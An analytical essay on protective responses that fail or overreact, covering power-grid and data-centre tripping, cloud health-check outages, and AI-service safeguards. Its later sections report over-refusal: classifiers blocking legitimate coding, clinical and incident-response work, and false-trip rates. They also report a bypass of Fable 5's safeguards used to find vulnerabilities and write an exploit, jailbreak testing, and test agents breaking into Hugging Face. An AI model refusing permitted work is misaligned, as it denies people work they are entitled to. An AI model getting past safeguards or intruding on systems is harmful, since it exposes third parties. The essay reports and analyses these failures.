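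Studies of learning have found similar effects. Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, and those with AI help scored about 50 per cent on a later quiz, against 67 per cent for the others, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026). The same review describes nearly 1,000 school students whose practice grades rose by 48 per cent with an AI tutor, but who scored 17 per cent lower than other students in exams without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which later performance depended more on how much people reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help. The tool's design can therefore matter, but *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that preventing AI from harming later performance is easier than making people better than they would have been without it.

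*When AI performs, what remains?* also reports that customer-support agents kept part of their productivity gains during outages of their AI system. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment that found neither a later loss of skill nor a lasting gain, and notes that the short experiments do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

These studies give better evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill than that it destroys a skill they already have. The failure to learn would matter most when experienced staff retire. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have.

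### Proving that people can work without AI

Under one proposal for hazardous industries such as chemical production, operators would have to prove they can work without AI before relying on it. A plant would have to run safely for up to 72 hours with its AI off and its ordinary automatic shutdown systems on. Managers would decide in advance which signs of trouble require switching off the AI and who may do it. They would also measure how long the staff take to regain stable control, with a target of perhaps 30 minutes. When the AI was switched back on after a real failure, it would at first only give advice.

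Such a test can reveal a fallback that people can't rely on in practice, like the F-22's emergency oxygen, which a pilot in winter clothing could barely reach. But passing a drill doesn't show that people can handle a failure that looks different. Both co-pilots of flight 447 had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier. According to the BEA, that session included none of the many failure messages they saw on the night of the crash, which may explain why they did not connect the fault with the procedure they had learned. Drills therefore need to vary, and some should come without warning.

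Regular work without AI may not be enough to preserve doctors' skill either. After the Polish centres introduced their tool, doctors still performed almost half of the colonoscopies in the study without it. If they did lose skill, that much practice did not prevent it.

When AI improves detection, doctors who practice without it also miss some adenomas they would otherwise have found. Suppose a hospital performs 40 colonoscopies a day on 250 days a year, or 10,000 in all. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors worked without AI on one day in ten, they would find adenomas in about 81 fewer patients a year. If this practice completely prevented a six-point drop in their detection rate without AI, they would find adenomas in about 7 more of the 120 patients seen during a three-day outage.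 The AI would have to be unavailable for about 34 working days a year for the additional detections to equal those missed during practice.

The true benefit of AI may be smaller than 8.1 points, in which case patients would lose less when doctors practise without it. Doctors could also train on recorded examinations, so that no patient goes without the tool. The balance is different in an aircraft, where one failed takeover can kill hundreds of people, but crews can practise in a simulator while the automation stays on during real flights.

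## Many protective responses firing at once: power grids, data centres and cloud services

When an autopilot disconnects, one crew has to cope with one aircraft. On a power grid or in a large cloud service, thousands of protective responses can fire within seconds, triggered by the same disturbance or by each other, before anyone has time to take over.

A rule that suits one machine can be dangerous when many machines follow it. Suppose 100 data centres each draw 30 megawatts (MW), and each disconnects to protect itself in one grid disturbance out of 100. If they do so independently, the grid loses an average of 30 MW of demand per disturbance, and the chance that ten or more disconnect together is less than one in ten million. If they all have the same settings and sense the same dip in voltage, they all disconnect together in one disturbance out of 100. The average loss is the same and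 each data centre is equally well protected, but the grid must now withstand a sudden loss of 3,000 MW of demand, roughly the output of three large power stations.

### The Iberian blackout

Shortly after 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation, and restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. The blackout was Europe's worst in more than 20 years and the first there caused by excessive voltage.

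Grid operators must control both frequency and voltage. Frequency falls across the whole grid when generators produce less than customers use. Voltage varies more from place to place. A long transmission line that carries little power tends to push the voltage up. Power stations can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work.

A generator disconnects when the voltage at its terminals is high enough to damage it. Disconnecting leaves the lines more lightly loaded and removes whatever reactive power the generator was absorbing. Both effects can raise the voltage at nearby generators, which may then reach their own limits.

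| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | The grid loses 355 MW of wind and solar generation around Granada. |
| 12:33:16 | It loses 727 MW of solar generation in Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 | It loses 928 MW of wind and solar generation across five provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal drop out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic systems start disconnecting customers. |
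| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect. |

The first three losses of generation totalled 2,010 MW, about 8 per cent of Spanish demand, within 20 seconds. Disconnecting customers is the usual remedy when generation falls short, but it leaves the lines with even less power to carry, which tends to raise the voltage. Disconnecting them could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

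A 49-member expert panel blamed the blackout on a combination of causes, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and the disconnections themselves, in a final report published by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026). The blackout had raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy, but the government rejected those doubts, Euronews reported (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). The panel emphasised how operators and power stations controlled voltage, though its findings don't settle every question about Spain's energy mix.

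Some disconnections may have been unnecessary for the grid. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* reports that manufacturers' data showed many small solar installations tripped on high voltage that day, and that such installations can be sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission grid is within its limits.

In this case, the test for a harmful protective response has to cover the generators as a group, because keeping any one of them connected would probably have changed little. If many had stayed connected longer, operators might have had time to bring the voltage down. But excessive voltage can wreck generators that stay connected, and a country takes far longer to restart with wrecked power stations than with intact ones that are switched off.

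### How data centres leave the grid

Electricity customers can disconnect from the grid in the same way as generators. A typical server keeps running for only about 20 milliseconds after its power fails, so data centres put an uninterruptible power supply between the grid and the computers. When the voltage dips, this equipment switches the servers to batteries or a flywheel, which can last until a diesel generator starts. The servers, including any that are training AI models, keep working, so the response succeeds for the data centre.

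In Virginia on the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Utilities set lines to reconnect automatically after a fault, because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, are temporary. This one was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect caused another fault. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the continent's grids, counted six faults in 82 seconds in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). The line's protection cleared every fault correctly, within 66 milliseconds, but data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switched to backup power.

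NERC traced most of the loss to a rule used inside the data centres. After three voltage dips within a minute, a building switches to backup power and stays on it until staff reconnect it to the grid by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this "3 strikes you're out". The rule makes sense for a single building, since repeated dips may warn of a longer outage. On 10 July the third dip came about 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

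Neither the automatic reconnection nor the counting rule was faulty, but nobody had designed them to work together. A rule that counted dips over 15 seconds instead of 60 would not have tripped during this sequence of faults, though a shorter window might miss a slower series of dips that does precede an outage. A designer who knew the line's reconnection schedule could have distinguished dips that followed that schedule from dips caused by a failing grid.

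Losing so much demand left the grid with too much generation. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, while the voltage rose to 7 per cent above its nominal level. Operators switched off equipment that supports the voltage, and nobody lost power.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, again after a fault on a single line in northern Virginia. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected, then the voltage rose, causing others drawing 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM, which runs the grid there and in all or part of 12 other states, saw total demand fall by about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the two waves combined. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said data centres were "disconnecting too early".

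The second wave resembled the Iberian cascade in that each disconnection tended to raise the voltage for the equipment that remained. Frequency fell in Spain because generation was lost, but rose in Virginia because demand was lost. PJM's region restored its balance within nine minutes, partly because the loss was less than 4 per cent of demand. The Virginia events are therefore near misses, but the amount of demand that can disconnect at once is growing with the number of data centres.

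### Rules for staying connected

NERC first sent grid companies recommendations, then found that most lacked adequate procedures for dealing with data centres. On 4 May 2026 it issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions". It asked grid companies to collect data centres' protection settings, study how much demand one fault could remove, and install devices that record what happens during a fault. It also asked them, where possible, to test new data centres by raising and lowering the voltage by 10 per cent while the computers are running. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for failing to take the actions.

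Six days before the July event, the federal energy regulator, FERC, set firmer deadlines in its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026). It required NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year and a plan for further standards by March 2027. The drafts that NERC (2026) published in August cover connection studies, operating data and the coordination of protection settings. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the proposed rules would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. In May, NERC was considering a registration threshold of 20 MW at 60 kilovolts. NERC and PJM both sent proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

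This first set of standards does not say how deep and long a voltage dip a data centre must withstand without disconnecting. This requirement, called ride-through, is the one most relevant to the Virginia events. PJM expects NERC to add it in 2027 and has drafted its own version in *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026). Such rules took effect in Texas on 1 August 2026, and Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that a draft NERC white paper recommends them as a starting point for the rest of the continent.

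Supporters of the data centre industry told Texas regulators that redesigning sites to comply would cost billions of dollars and take years, according to E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers*. The state's grid operator replied that data centres were already disconnecting during ordinary faults. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, agrees that some existing equipment cannot ride through a dip and that some changes would take years. But he argues that the industry copied the same designs from site to site, so that "correlated design produced correlated tripping". He wants data centres to drop the counting rule and utilities to publish their reconnection schedules.

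The cost objection is strongest where a site would need new equipment. It is weaker for the counting rule, which was involved in most of the 2024 loss and can largely be changed through settings. Riding through a dip helps the grid but adds some risk for the owner, because it exposes servers to more of the disturbance. Owners have little reason to accept that risk unless they are required to, because switching to batteries has almost no downside for them and the consequences fall on the grid.

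### When data centres overheat

Cooling equipment is sensitive to voltage dips as well, and almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. Processors have temperature sensors, and many start throttling somewhere between 80 and 100°C by lowering their speed and voltage. The heat from switching is roughly proportional to the speed multiplied by the square of the voltage. Cutting the speed by 20 per cent and the voltage by 10 per cent therefore leaves

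0.8 × 0.9² ≈ 0.65,

or about 35 per cent less heat. If the chip still gets hotter, it switches off.

Throttling affects AI training more than most work, because thousands of processors compute each step together and wait for the slowest one. A single hot chip can slow the whole job. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, midday heat made the speed vary by 1 to 2 per cent over the day, which is a small loss in return for protecting the hardware.

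A whole hall is harder to protect. If the cooling stops in a hall with 1 MW of servers and 2,000 cubic metres of air, the air would warm by about 25°C a minute if it absorbed all the heat. Metal, walls and cold water in the pipes absorb much of it, but staff may still have only minutes to act. Many servers are rated for incoming air of up to about 35°C. Each operator sets its own temperature limits for shutting down a hall, and may switch off equipment in stages before individual machines shut themselves down.

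On 30 August 2023, a dip in grid voltage stopped all five chillers that were cooling two data halls at a Microsoft site in the Sydney area. According to Microsoft's post-incident review, the chillers did not restart automatically, and the night team of three was too small to restart them by hand before the water in the cooling system got too hot. A temperature limit on the chillers then prevented them from starting, and staff had to switch off servers so that the water could cool. Customers lost access to computing, storage and databases, in some cases for more than a day.

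The chillers' temperature limit was reasonable in itself, because very hot water can damage them. But the water was hot because the chillers had stopped, so the longer they stayed off, the harder they were to restart. The two spare chillers did not solve this. They had been through the same voltage dip as the others, so only one of them came back and stayed on.

### Facebook, October 2021

Cloud companies use health checks, automatic tests that remove a server or a whole site from service if it seems faulty, so that users reach a healthy one instead. At Facebook, health checks also covered the name servers, which translate a name such as facebook.com into a machine's numerical address. Each site with name servers announced to the rest of the internet how to reach them, and withdrew the announcement if it lost contact with Facebook's main data centres.

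On 4 October 2021, a faulty command during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but missed it. ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*, which draws on Facebook's own account, explains that the name servers could no longer reach the data centres. They treated this as a sign of an unhealthy connection and stopped announcing the routes by which the rest of the internet reached them. If one site had done this, users would have been sent to a better one, but every site did it at once. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* says it looked from outside as if someone had "pulled the cables" from the data centres. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for about six hours.

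The withdrawal did not cause the outage. Even if the name servers had kept giving out the right addresses, people couldn't have used most services, because the network behind them was down. The withdrawal more clearly hindered the repair. According to Facebook, the loss of its name servers broke many of the internal tools that engineers normally used to investigate and fix outages. The engineers had to go to the data centres in person, where security measures slowed them down.

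Facebook then brought its services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of all users could have overloaded the electrical equipment and the software. NERC raises the same concern about data centres that return to the grid without coordination after a fault.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Health checks did more direct damage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure in its Virginia region that lasted more than 14 hours.

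| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October, 23:48 | A software fault deletes the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. |
| 20 October, 02:25 | Engineers have restored the addresses, but the system that manages AWS's servers becomes overloaded. |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting parts of the overloaded system. |
| 05:28 | The system recovers. New servers start, but their network settings arrive late. |
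| 05:30 | Some customers' load balancers, which spread requests across servers, begin to have connection errors. |
| 09:36 | Engineers turn off the automatic removal of capacity after failed health checks. The connection errors end. |
| 14:09 | Engineers turn it back on. |

The load balancers' health checks had started testing new servers before the servers' network settings arrived. The checks failed even when the servers and load balancers were healthy, then succeeded a little later, so equipment kept leaving and rejoining the service. This switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its results. The delays triggered a stronger protective response, which moved traffic away from entire groups of data centres. Customers' applications failed to connect where the remaining capacity was too small.

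This case passes the test for a harmful protective response more clearly than most. When engineers turned off the response, the healthy equipment returned to service and the connection errors stopped. The outage began with the database, but the health checks turned a delay in setting up new servers into a loss of working servers.

During the same outage, a related mistake locked legitimate customers out of AWS's support centre for nearly three hours. Its designers had planned for the centre to bypass an internal account system if that system stopped responding, but that night the system returned invalid responses instead.

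### Overload that sustains itself

AWS's server-management system stayed overloaded for almost two hours after engineers had fixed the database. The system keeps a temporary lease on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes. Many leases expired during the database failure. The system then tried to renew them all but made no progress, because there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue.

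Computer scientists call this a metastable failure: an overload that continues after its original cause has gone, because the system's own reaction keeps it going. Retries are a common reason. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If a request fails, the sender tries up to three more times. A brief fault makes every request fail, so the load rises to

700 × 4 = 2,800 requests a second.

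When the fault ends, the service is still receiving almost three times as many requests as it can handle. It keeps working on requests whose senders have already given up, so nearly all requests fail and the retries continue. For the service to recover without a change to the retry rule, new requests would have to fall below 250 a second, because 250 × 4 = 1,000. A service that easily handled 700 new requests a second before the fault therefore cannot recover on its own while they keep arriving at that rate. Suddenly withdrawing an AI model from all its users could start a similar overload in whatever model they switch to.

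Engineers can break the loop by refusing some of the work, as AWS did by hand at 04:14. AWS has since said it will automatically limit incoming work in another of its systems, based on queue length. Limiting retries also works. If retries can add no more than 10 per cent to the load, the service in the example receives at most 770 requests a second and recovers as soon as the fault ends.

Random delays keep many machines from acting at the same moment. If 10,000 computers lose a connection together and each retries after exactly 10 seconds, all 10,000 requests arrive at once. If each instead waits a random time between 0 and 20 seconds, the average wait is still 10 seconds, but only about 500 requests arrive each second. Germany applied the same idea to its solar panels. Its rules had required small installations to disconnect as soon as the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz, and by 2011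 their disconnection could have removed several gigawatts from the grid at once. The government then ordered the owners of about 300,000 installations to reset them to disconnect at different frequencies.

Another remedy is to limit how much equipment a health check may remove. Suppose ten servers share 900 requests a second and each can handle 120. Eight servers can handle 960, which is enough, but seven can handle only 840, so the health check should remove no more than two. After the October outage, AWS said it would add such a limit to its load balancers.

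If most health checks fail together, many load balancers ignore the results and use every server. Independent faults rarely break most servers at once, so a problem with the checks or the network connecting them to the servers is often more likely. If the servers are healthy, ignoring the checks keeps the service running. If a bad software update has broken most of them, many requests will fail, but they would probably have failed anyway because the few healthy servers could not carry the load. The main exception is a fault that makes servers return wrong answers or damage data, because using those servers can be worse than an outage.

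Power station operators cannot simply ignore protection in the same way, because excessive voltage can destroy their equipment. Ride-through rules instead specify how far and for how long the voltage must deviate from its normal range before equipment may disconnect. The rules must leave enough margin for the equipment to survive, which limits how much they can help the grid.

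## Automatic blocks, throttles and shutdowns in AI services

AI companies run their models in data centres, so their services have the same health checks and overload problems as other cloud services. They also have protective responses that act on what people ask and what the model writes. These guard against harm outside the service, such as someone using a model's answer to break into a hospital's computers.

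### What can stop a request

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Fable 5 why a login page rejects valid passwords. The request first has to pass a rate limit. Many services give each account a stock of requests that refills at a steady rate. If the stock holds 50 requests and refills by one a second, a person typing questions won't use it up. An agent that sends ten requests a second will empty it in under six seconds, and after that only one request a second gets through. The service rejects the rest with an error, and the agent has to wait and try again.

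Safety classifiers then check both the request and the model's output, which can reveal a danger that the request did not. But checking the output may stop an answer halfway. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that some customers may receive an error in the middle of a response.

Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, would answer flagged requests instead, and promised to tell users whenever this happened. If the cybersecurity classifier flagged the login question by mistake, the programmer would probably still get a useful answer, which is why Anthropic prefers using a fallback model to refusing outright.

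For certain versions of its GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI may hold a response while an additional automated check runs. The user can wait or retry with a faster, weaker model. OpenAI explains on its help pages that after a run of requests that look risky, these checks can apply to everything the account sends, including questions unrelated to security or biology.

Suspending an account goes further. Suppose a company offers a tutoring app to 20,000 students through OpenAI's programming interface. If the company doesn't attach a separate identifier to each student's requests, suspicious activity by a few students can cause the whole company to lose access to the model, because they all depend on one account. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend one student after a human review and warnings. A suspension can last seven days, though customers can appeal sooner.

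Some Claude models can also end a conversation. Anthropic added this feature to its chat apps in August 2025 for rare cases in which a user persists with abusive or harmful requests, mainly as a precaution in case models have some form of welfare. The user can start a new conversation straight away, so ending one by mistake does little harm.

### How often harmless requests trip the classifiers

Anthropic expected many false trips when it released Fable 5. The classifiers block clearly dangerous requests and ambiguous ones, such as finding security flaws. They also block a band of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". A wide margin makes dangerous requests less likely to get through. It also helps against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, because a minor jailbreak may unlock only the probably harmless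 requests in the margin.

Fable 5's margin was much wider than in any earlier launch, and in biology the classifiers blocked almost every query. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. The company has since adjusted the classifiers several times:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
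|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Classifiers trip in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns after its withdrawal, with a new cybersecurity classifier | More false trips during routine coding and debugging |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology diversions |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 launches with narrower cybersecurity safeguards | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool |

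The 5 per cent figure includes justified trips. Suppose classifiers trip in 4,000 of 100,000 sessions. If 3,000 of those sessions involved misuse, the other 1,000 were false trips, which affected about 1 per cent of harmless sessions. If only 100 involved misuse, there were 3,900 false trips, which affected about 3.9 per cent of harmless sessions. The second case is more plausible because dangerous requests are rare, but the published figure is compatible with both.

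An average over all users also hides large differences between them. SecurityBrief quotes a security practitioner who took the false trip rate to be 5 per cent and found in testing that legitimate security prompts tripped the classifiers significantly more often. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure, because a security team may ask about software vulnerabilities all day, while most people never ask about them.

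Anthropic has published lower rates for classifiers with a narrower target. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested a system aimed mainly at questions about chemical and biological weapons, which raised the share of real traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 the company reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent for a later version. Fable 5's classifiers cover far more subjects, so these rates don't apply to them.

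Even a low rate can interrupt a long task. If a classifier trips falsely on one harmless request in 1,000, a conversation of ten requests has about a 1 per cent chance of an interruption. For an agent that makes 200 requests, the chance is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18 per cent.

This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so an agent repairing a firewall would face more interruptions than one formatting a spreadsheet.

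The later reductions help users, but they are hard to turn into error rates. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions, while ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports 60 per cent fewer false positives. These measures differ: if 90 of every 100 interventions had been false, removing 60 per cent of the false ones would cut total interventions by only 54 per cent. The two figures match only if almost every earlier intervention was false, or if some other change made up the difference. Anthropic also now permits Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, so some interventions that once counted as correct would now count as false positives.

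The remaining safeguards reduce what users can do. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computing tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent with its normal safeguards. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, scored 60.9 per cent. The normal safeguards therefore reduced the score by about one-twelfth. These figures come from Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*, on the blog of Waxell, which sells software for supervising agents. The benchmark is not a sample of ordinary work, and Anthropic may intend to block some of the blocked tasks.

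False trips can also lead people to avoid the protection, as when plant operators bypass a troublesome shutdown system. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Users who switch may choose a model with equally good safeguards or one with none.

None of these figures measures missed trips. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous uses, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. When Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August, it checked that the new version still generally tripped on harmful and dual-use research. That is reassuring, but judging whether the change was worthwhile would also require knowing how many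 more dangerous requests now get through.

### Diversion without notice

Users who know they have been diverted to a weaker model can rephrase the question, check the answer more carefully or use another service. The fallback is much less safe if they think they are still using the stronger model.

OpenAI's coding service, Codex, diverts some flagged requests. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out, so it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a user complained that Codex had silently switched to the older GPT-5.2. The user had noticed that responses were slower and felt different, then found the older model's name in a log from 12 February.

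The log is good evidence that the older model answered that request, but not of why. A software bug that flagged the wrong people may have been responsible. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, the blogger Vaughan (2026) reports that by April, Codex displayed a notice when it diverted a request. After repeated flags, it could divert all of an account's requests until the user obtained special approval or the restriction expired. Vaughan also points to dozens of complaints about mistaken flags. People who have no trouble rarely report it, so the complaints show which kinds of work are affected but not how often. OpenAI now lets users choose to retry with a weaker GPT-5.6 model and says this control will not switch models without telling the user.

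Anthropic designed one of Fable 5's safeguards to weaken answers without telling the user when it detected requests about developing the most advanced AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this in the 319-page document accompanying the release and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic apologised and promised to replace the safeguard with one that visibly diverted requests to Opus 4.8.

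In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company justified the secrecy by saying that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden one can cover a narrower set of requests, with very few false trips. But users who don't know the safeguard has tripped can't report a mistake, which makes that low rate harder to check. They may also act on the weakened answer. For example, a researcher might abandon a good experiment because of the model's poor advice.

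### Hugging Face and other urgent work

The best-documented case of a safety classifier obstructing urgent work comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, but Hugging Face did not know this when its security team began to investigate.

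The team wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would normally take. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the log from leaving the company.

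Hugging Face did not report how much time it lost to the blocks or attribute any damage to them. The blocks clearly obstructed the investigation, but there is no evidence that the intruders did more harm as a result. A smaller organisation without the hardware or staff to run a large model itself might have fared worse.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable, though Hugging Face's account does not name them. If that is right, the stronger model and the kind of model that normally serves as its fallback both refused the same material. A fallback does little to correct a false trip if similar material also triggers its own refusals.

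The incident quickly became part of a political argument. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it showed that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said responders could not have their tools refuse to examine malicious code or have their accounts flagged, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Delangue has an interest in the question because his business depends on openly available models. His company was more cautious in its disclosure, stating explicitly that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

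Sacks's conclusion goes too far, because an attacker could submit the same log to find out why an attack had failed. The classifier needs information about the user that the text does not contain. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer looser safeguards to security professionals they have vetted. This would help a team like Hugging Face's only if the team had obtained approval before the attack, because it can't wait for approval while intruders are in its network. Hugging Face advised others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

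In medicine, the evidence points to obstruction more than injury. Before the August revision, Fable 5's classifiers diverted clinical tasks and everyday questions about laboratory results and symptoms to a weaker model, which still answered them. Anthropic called the effect frustrating but did not report harm to any patient. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, filed a bug report about diversions in Claude Code, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, but this is a single complaint. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to a weaker model, now Opus 5, because Anthropic considers such work useful for both medicine and weapons. A vaccine researcher may see this as a false trip, although it follows the company's rule.

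### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost all access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which the company had released only to selected security organisations. People ordered this shutdown, but it still shows what can happen when an AI model suddenly becomes unavailable.

The US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Perez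 cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

The government's order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans. The F-22's leak protection had a similar limitation, since it closed every bleed air valve regardless of where the leak was.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back the next day, after almost 19 days. Some subscribers could use at most half their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and customers who used it through other companies' cloud services waited longer.

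The new classifier that accompanied its return blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Antipov (2026) reported on the Russian site SecurityLab that programmers were complaining about needless blocks by 4 July. Anthropic said the security gain was small, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

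The suspension of Fable 5 was a mild test of what happens when users suddenly lose a model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. All the company's other models still worked, including Opus 4.8, which was already Fable 5's fallback. Losing every model from one company after years of relying on them would be much harder to cope with.

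NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article by a law firm, reports that UK users lost access without warning. It illustrates the possible damage with a hypothetical accountancy practice whose agent registers new clients, runs compliance checks and sends out contracts. The practice might tolerate a stoppage of a few days, but one of several weeks could be disastrous. The article also quotes Anthropic's standard terms, under which the company may suspend a service that the law prohibits and accepts no liability for a customer's losses. The customer therefore bears most of the losses from a sudden stop and has the strongest reason to prepare a fallback.

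### Agents halted between steps

Stopping an agent does not undo its earlier actions. According to Kelly, OpenAI warned in September 2026 that the safeguards on its Astra model might flag legitimate work, including long-running tasks, and cause it to be "slowed, paused, or stopped". On OpenAI's API, a paused task ends.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to move a million customers' addresses from an old database table to a new one. The agent first locks the addresses so that nobody can change them during the move. It then copies 10,000 records at a time, deleting each batch from the old table after copying it. When it finishes, it will point the shop's website to the new table and remove the lock.

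After 64 batches, a safety classifier misclassifies the repeated deletions as sabotage and halts the agent. The new table holds 640,000 addresses and the old one 360,000. The website still reads the old table, so it can't find an address for 64 per cent of customers. Those customers can't re-enter their addresses because the lock is still on. No data has been lost, but the shop is worse off than if the agent had never started or had finished.

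The same halt would have been almost harmless if the agent had copied everything before deleting anything, because the website could have kept using the complete old table. The lock would still have been a problem unless it had been set to expire automatically.

Databases already offer some protection through transactions, groups of changes that take effect either completely or not at all. If the agent loses its connection during a transaction, the database undoes the unfinished changes, which is called rollback. But one transaction covering a million records could hold up other users for a long time, so engineers often divide the work into batches, each with its own transaction. They then save a checkpoint, a record of progress from which the work can resume. If the agent saves each batch's number in the same transaction as the batch, the checkpoint will always match the data.

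Payments are harder to reverse, because the bank's records are outside the company's database. Suppose an agent pays a supplier's invoice for £4,800, and a monitor halts the agent after the bank sends the money but before the agent records the payment. The company's accounts still show the invoice as unpaid. If a clerk or another agent pays it again, the supplier receives £9,600. Restoring the accounts to an earlier checkpoint would not help, since the bank would still have sent the money. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference and save it before contacting the bank. Whoever resumes the task sends the same reference, and the bank recognises the repeat.

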